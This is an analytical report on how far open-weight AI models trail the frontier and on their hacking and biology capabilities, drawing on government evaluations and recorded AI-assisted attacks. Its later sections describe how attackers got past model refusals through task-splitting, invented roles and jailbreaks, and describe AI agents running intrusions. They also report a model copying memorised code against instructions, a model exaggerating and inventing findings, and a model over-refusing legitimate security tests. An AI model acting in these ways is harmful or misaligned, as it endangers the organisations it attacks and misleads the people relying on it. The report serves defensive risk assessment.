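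Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's scores, shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points in November 2026, about 15 more than the best model of April. Epoch changed its statistical method that month, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. If the jump is real, the frontier has been gaining roughly 25 points a year, and a six-month lag now amounts to about 13 points instead of 7. That would match Nelson and Phelps's model, in which the follower falls further behind even though its lag in time barely changes.

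### One model, two answers

GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) therefore puts the lag at 3.4 months (103 days).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator, tested the same model and got a longer lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months before. CAISI's scale works much like Epoch's, with a capability for each model and a difficulty for each question or task, and it drew on 15 benchmarks and 35 models. So the 3.4 months is the time since a closed model first got the same total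 on one company's index, and the six months comes from a comparison of estimated ability across a different set of tests. Some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of tests matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: advanced school mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
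| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 looks like a frontier model on the science and mathematics tests, but all three models score close to the maximum on those. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, GPT-5.5 scores nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. A faulty set-up probably doesn't explain this, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. But PortBench is also harder, so we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the gap comes from the test being private.

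The choice of index also affects whether the lag seems to be shrinking. On Artificial Analysis' index, yaroslavvb found that it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Doubleword's company blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a straight line through such data until the lag reached zero. That date has passed, and open-weight models are still some months behind. The blog post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the exercise with ECI scores and doesn't find the same steep fall.

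### Why private tests show a longer lag

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions secret, and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. These figures, from the first half of 2026, are based on about 110 comparisons on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which is the opposite of the trend on Artificial Analysis' index.

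The most likely cause is that developers of open-weight models fit them more closely to public tests. Some test questions may end up in the training data because people discuss them online. Developers may also adjust a model until it scores higher on a well-known test, which can happen without the model getting much better at anything else. Developers of closed models do this too, but they have more paying customers to learn from and less need to attract attention with a score. Epoch gives the same reason why its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

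Other causes would make the private lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and run the model through another company, whose version may have bugs. OpenAI has had access to some questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that counts as private, and developers of closed models may have seen other private questions that testers sent through their services. Private benchmarks also include more tests of reasoning, in which open-weight models may be weaker. And testers try more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances of a lucky high score.

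These problems probably don't explain the whole difference, since CAISI avoided the hosting problem and still found a large gap on its private test. For judging how long defenders have to prepare, 8 to 10 months is probably the better estimate of the lag in general ability. But an attacker may need only one narrow skill, and the lag for that skill could be shorter.

### Copying, distillation and compute

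Even a ten-month lag is short given the difference in resources. According to Anson Ho's Epoch AI newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Ho considers three ways a developer with less compute might keep up.

Such a developer could find better training methods than its richer rivals. Having less compute does encourage developers to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has invented several techniques that save compute. But Ho expects any advantage in methods to go to the leaders, because testing new methods also takes compute and the richest companies can afford to hire the best researchers.

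Copying published or leaked ideas is quicker. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Seeing that something works saves a follower from many dead ends. The follower must still work out the details and run its own training, which might take three months, and leaders can copy followers' ideas too. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy other companies' results.

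Distillation gets the most attention. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens of Claude's output, which is plausibly enough, since distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion. How much distillation helped is harder to establish.

The R1 experiment gives some idea of how much distillation helps. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, distilled by training on R1's answers, scored 94.3 and 62.1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 on MATH but only 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give about 25. Ho estimates that distillation saved several times the initial training compute on GPQA Diamond and a factor of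 hundreds or more on MATH, so mathematics results alone would greatly overstate its benefit.

Across a broader range of tests, the American model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Ho guesses that distillation saves several-fold but not tenfold, on evidence Ho calls "patchy". Distillation also can't replace the long trial-and-error training that reasoning models need. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* similarly argues that distillation makes the last part of the gap cheaper to close but doesn't explain the whole Chinese lead in open models. It is an investor's argument and does not measure the effect.

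The formula for the wait between a large and a small training budget also gives a rough test of whether distillation is needed to explain the lag. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both improve at the same rate, the lag in years is ln(10)/ln(yearly growth in effective compute), where effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Developers also buy more compute, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on it grows fourfold a year. Ho guesses that the overall gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, so we can assume that the follower's compute grows as fast. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, the effective compute gap shrinks from a factor of 10 to 3.3.

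| Source of progress | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation saves threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods only (6-fold a year) | 15 months | 8 months |
| Better methods and more compute (24-fold a year) | 9 months | 4.5 months |

In the more realistic second row, a follower that did no distillation would be nine months behind, which is about the lag on private benchmarks. The shorter lag on public benchmarks would require a roughly threefold saving, from distillation or anything else. Whether distillation explains China's position therefore depends on which lag one believes. Distillation may also help more on public tests than in ordinary use, since Ho warns that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. If closed developers stopped distillation altogether, the calculation suggests that the lag would grow by a few months at most.

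### Falling prices and home computers

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year, and someone with a hundredth of a company's budget could afford the same use of AI after about 1.8 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year. It also cites earlier estimates for two mathematics tests. These range from about 3-fold to 24-fold a year, so the rate depends heavily on the test.

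These are prices for using models, and part of their fall comes from competition between sellers. Lower prices don't make anyone publish weights sooner. For a latecomer state, they mainly mean that a public service needs fewer chips once the weights are out.

The same progress also produces models small enough to run on a single machine. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on one high-end gaming chip, which costs under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them was EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that South Korea's LG AI Research released in July 2025. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75 per cent for OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier, and was within two points of o1 on two other measures.

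Epoch thinks the practical lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are particularly likely to perform better on tests than in real work. The finding also predates the giant models of 2026, such as Kimi K3, which needs a cluster of data-centre chips. But the wait for a version that runs at home affects misuse more than the wait for the first release, because a person with a gaming computer doesn't have to rent chips from a company that might notice what they are used for.

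### From release to use

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had it long before then. OpenAI published o3's results in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025, nearly four months later, which is as long as Epoch's average lag. Companies also keep some models for themselves or for selected customers, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results. The lag behind the best model in existence is therefore longer than the lag behind the best released one. However, missing results also made the gap at the time of Epoch's October 2025 estimate look larger than it was, because several recent open-weight models had too few results to count.

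High scores don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of any model. An open-weight model that reaches the same score six months later may still be more than six months behind in a ministry or a hospital, where tasks are longer and messier than those in a benchmark.

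People also do not always adopt a model once it is released. CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. A month later, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, a weaker open-weight model from OpenAI. A state's wait to use a model after its release depends on the state's chips and staff, and could easily exceed the lag between open-weight models and the frontier. Officials who are allowed to buy access to a closed frontier model can avoid both delays and use it from the day it is released, for as long as the developer and the developer's government permit.

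## Laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities in open-weight models

A general benchmark score reveals little about whether a downloaded model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a virus, so government institutes and research groups test for those skills separately. Most of the public results concern hacking, because a tester can give a model some software to attack and see whether it gets in. Biology is harder to test, since the result depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory with a model's help.

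### Seventy tasks and a simulated company network

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and five attempts at each. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technically minded beginner, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 a practitioner with up to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than that.

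GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The expert level had only eight tasks, so a single task could noticeably change the result there. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

A real break-in requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 computers in four separate sections, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when new.

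AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must have been more than seven months. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. If models are losing track, ordinary improvements in handling long tasks would make them better attackers too.

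According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured offensive cyber tasks by how long human experts need for them, and found that the task length at which a model succeeds half the time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At this pace, a model *m* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(m/5.7) times as long. A lag of four to seven months therefore means a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, and the older lag of six to ten months means a factor of 2.1 to 3.4.

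Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts don't help if the model always fails at the same obstacle. The fairest comparison uses short tasks that both models in each pair always solved. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

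AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter than measured. But the open-weight models had only matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and the July study could not show whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

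### Kimi K3 falls short of full control

Those jumps were largest in building exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. The US evaluator CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 on this skill and on hacking puzzles, with these scores in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
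| ExploitBench: building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on the puzzles but far behind it on exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models hid this difference because both scored close to the maximum.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot AI published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored a few points lower in CAISI's own test, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

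ExploitBench contains 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns marks for partial progress, such as making the program crash. The most serious result is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did it in 20 on average. A model that fails 41 times in a row is unlikely to have a true success rate above about 7 per cent.

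In the 32-step attack on the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Reaching step 17 is probably less than half the work, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven runs.

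At a success rate of one in ten, someone who tried 22 times would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is worrying if attempts are easy to repeat. But the simulated network has no staff watching it and no security software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Its builders made sure that a route through it existed. On a real network, the first few failures might alert someone who could shut the attacker out.

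UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody directs it and gives it initial access. This is still a problem for a latecomer state whose clinics and town halls run old software and have no security staff, because their networks may resemble the simulated network more than a bank's does.

### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement about its lag

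Open-weight models improved again within weeks. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored lower, so open-weight models no longer lagged on this test.

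Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, announced in April. They find that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help, which suggests a lag of four to five months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the Cyber ECI, and finds that GLM-5.3 scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

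Barry's figure is the best single estimate, because it doesn't depend on one test or on a developer's view of its own or a rival's product. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes work by the security company Irregular that gives one reason to distrust a test of known flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

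Closed models also memorize code, so this doesn't necessarily change the lag. But such tests overstate how well a model would do on software it has never seen, such as a ministry's own tax system. Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and published its results on 30 October. The news site 日本時事新聞, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

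### Turning Firefox's repairs into attacks

Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM-5.3 on real, current software. The makers of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, publish fixes to its code before the next version reaches users. In between, anyone can read a fix and work out the flaw in the version people are still using. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this interval the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take skilled people a long time, so few attackers could do it.

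The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model produced a web page that could read a file from any visitor's computer without a further click. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. The fastest attack took 12 hours, and none took more than 48.

The Firefox work as a whole cost the researchers much more, over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for the model to work in. A criminal would also have to pay some of that, but only once. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same attack should now be harder.

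Anthropic had run a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. GLM-5.3 scored six out of six on an easier test, in which the attacker needed only one usable repair in each version. If 8 in 18 repairs are usable, a version with five repairs has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one usable repair. Mythos Preview's exploits also let the attacker run code, while Epoch's researchers aimed to read a file. The two results therefore don't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

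GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although the researchers also spent about $100,000 on that attempt. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They take no position on whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them to users, and to deliver them faster.

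### What the models refuse

None of the companies that Ament and colleagues used to run GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work, and the model never refused to do it. The researchers had called it a security exercise, but they write that they otherwise acted as a real attacker would.

Whether a model refuses a request seems to depend heavily on the wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI also got no refusals from GLM-5.2, either on offensive hacking tasks or on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it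 from attempting any of the attacks in the joint British and American tests.

Stricter refusals can hinder defenders, because testing one's own network looks much like attacking someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test of the model. A hospital technician with a legitimate reason to run similar tests might have the same difficulty.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals remain in downloaded copies. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques 64 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which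 makes Claude, sells a competing product, but the joint tests of Kimi K3 and SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of requests, affecting both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can fix their models for every user at once, which Z.ai can't do for downloaded copies.

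CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards in its capability tests to measure the most they could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The measured lag between closed and open-weight models can therefore understate how much an open release matters. Suppose a closed model can first build a certain kind of exploit in February but refuses to do so for strangers, and an open-weight model can build it in August. The measured lag is six months, but a criminal who can't get round the refusals has no access to the skill until August. The open release matters less for a criminal who already has a good jailbreak.

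Most attempts to make refusals permanent have failed, because brief retraining undoes them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remaining data. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and still lacked knowledge of biological threats after further training on 300 million tokens of text about them. Earlier methods had seldom lasted beyond a few dozen rounds of retraining.

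However, the filtered models could use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as ordinary programming.

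### Biology on a screen and in the laboratory

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous they could make the model, rather than what it would refuse. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it further on biology tasks with web access and on hacking puzzles. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models.

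This test design suits open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and newer models have long since overtaken the one it tested. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

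A beginner with correct answers may still be unable to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus employed in gene therapy. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous topics.

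Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The statistical range for the success rate with models runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, though this difference could still be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

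People with models also got further before they failed, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often proposed wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Much of what beginners lack is probably tacit knowledge, as in Gilli and Gilli's account of jet engines.

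*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people who could program took on longer tasks, usually one each. With a model's help, beginners were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. The samples are small, but the difference between this fourfold gain and an uncertain 1.4-fold gain in laboratory work suggests that question-based tests greatly overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

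Both groups of researchers studied closed models, and no comparable trial exists for an open-weight one. Given the general lag, open-weight models had probably caught up by early 2026 with the mid-2025 models that Hong and colleagues tested. The trial is therefore some evidence that the open-weight models available then would not have given many beginners a virologist's skills. It is weaker evidence about the stronger models of late 2026, and very weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a model's advice.

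### Who can use the preparation time

AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the defenders had a head start of four to five months.

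Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to help find security bugs in Firefox. It fixed 423 in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and sorting their results. An organisation with the same model and less experienced staff would probably have found fewer bugs.

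The head start also creates a risk, because every flaw that defenders find leads to a published repair, and GLM-5.3 can turn some of those repairs into attacks on people who haven't installed them. Updating quickly therefore matters more as defenders fix more flaws.

Latecomer states benefit automatically from fixes to widely used software. A ministry whose staff browse with Firefox got Mozilla's 423 fixes for free. But Mozilla was not checking the ministry's own land registry or tax portal. The state would have needed an invitation from an American company to test those systems with a frontier model before attackers could use a similar one. The US government could also have interrupted the service, as it did for Anthropic's foreign users in June.

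States without such an invitation often have to wait for a capable open-weight model, which attackers can download the same day. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that restricted access leaves smaller security teams and open-source developers without good tools. The company gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but its two-week delay was much shorter than the months Glasswing's members had.

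For these states, the lag matters less than how soon they can use the model after its release. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so the price of computing isn't the main obstacle. A state with its own chips can also test confidential systems without sending their code abroad. These states most need engineers who can set up the tests, tell real flaws from false alarms and fix the flaws. Japan has such engineers, and its institute published its assessment of GLM-5.3 two months after the weights were released. A country without them can still install other people's fixes, but Epoch's experiment suggests it may have less than two days to do so.

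## Recorded misuse and defence

The first publicly reported cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI model used a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's tool that lets a model write software and run commands, against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as scouting networks, exploiting flaws, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. Human operators stepped in at a few decision points, and only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

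The hackers got round Claude's refusals by lying to it. According to MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack methods, they split the attack into small tasks and gave the model invented roles. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the hackers passed the work off as defensive testing. Most of their other tools were unsophisticated and freely available. Claude exaggerated its findings and made up some results, so the hackers had to check its work by hand.

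For this group, a hosted model was a good enough substitute for open weights, which supports Commey's assumption that sophisticated adversaries find other routes. But Anthropic could watch the attack and interrupt it because the model ran on its servers. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own chips, nobody could have done that, but the hackers would have had a weaker tool, since open-weight models of that period were six to ten months behind in AISI's hacking tests.

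### Attacks with open-weight models

By mid-2026, attackers were combining tools from closed and open-weight developers. In June, the security firm Hunt.io found a campaign that used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan how to evade defences, rework exploits and build phishing pages to steal passwords. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints. In *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, Poireault (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on Asian organisations.

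A series of bank hacks in South Korea is the best evidence of what AI can do for an unskilled attacker. The first came to light on 30 September 2026. Three weeks later, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed personal information on roughly 100,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike traced an attacker's servers and found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for penetration testing (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX automates this with AI agents, models that act by themselves over many steps.

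In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled an attacker who targeted banks to do. Meyers answered, "All of it." The attacker's AI agents found flaws in websites and carried out SQL injections, which enter database commands into a web page to make the site reveal its data. They mostly got in through side systems for employees and loan brokers, not the banks' core systems. Meyers said the attacks succeeded because those side systems were so poorly secured.

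*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was the main model behind ARTEX. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. Some coverage, including *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), named Claude as one of the attacker's tools. But Claude Code can run other developers' models, so finding it on a server doesn't prove that anyone used Claude. The same doubt applies to the campaign that Hunt.io found.

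The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). So the attacker probably hadn't downloaded the main model and was already using a closed substitute. Open weights may still have helped indirectly, because any company can host a published model, which keeps prices low and lets a customer banned by one host go to another.

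The Korean hacks are better evidence of how little skill such an attack now takes than of a danger from Chinese models, although the House Homeland Security Committee presents them as an early warning about those models. If DeepSeek had never published a model, the attacker could have tried the same work with Grok, perhaps at a higher price. The hacks did real harm. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 to 655.4 trillion won in 11 days, or about 3 per cent, though customers may have moved some of the money for other reasons.

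Later in October, a state-backed group used the same tool on a larger scale. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group linked to China that ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including several foreign ministries. In Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), Meyers said that ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a human hacker typically manages up to 40.

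Counts of Vapor Panda's victims vary widely. CrowdStrike told Kapko that the group had compromised about 70 per cent of its targets, or roughly 140, but this includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a stricter figure of nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed what the hackers did after getting in.

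A group like this has many substitutes for DeepSeek, including its own trained hackers and the closed models that Chinese spies used in 2025. AI made the group faster, and DeepSeek's low price could matter because attacking 200 organisations at once means paying for many model runs.

Attackers have also used similar tools in the United States. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA found that the attackers used the same methods and exploited the same weaknesses as before, but worked faster and reached more organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency would not say how many federal agencies had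 been victims. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe hackers used ARTEX in intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. But ARTEX works with several models, so identifying the tool doesn't establish whether an attack depended on open weights.

### Armed forces and states with weaker programmes

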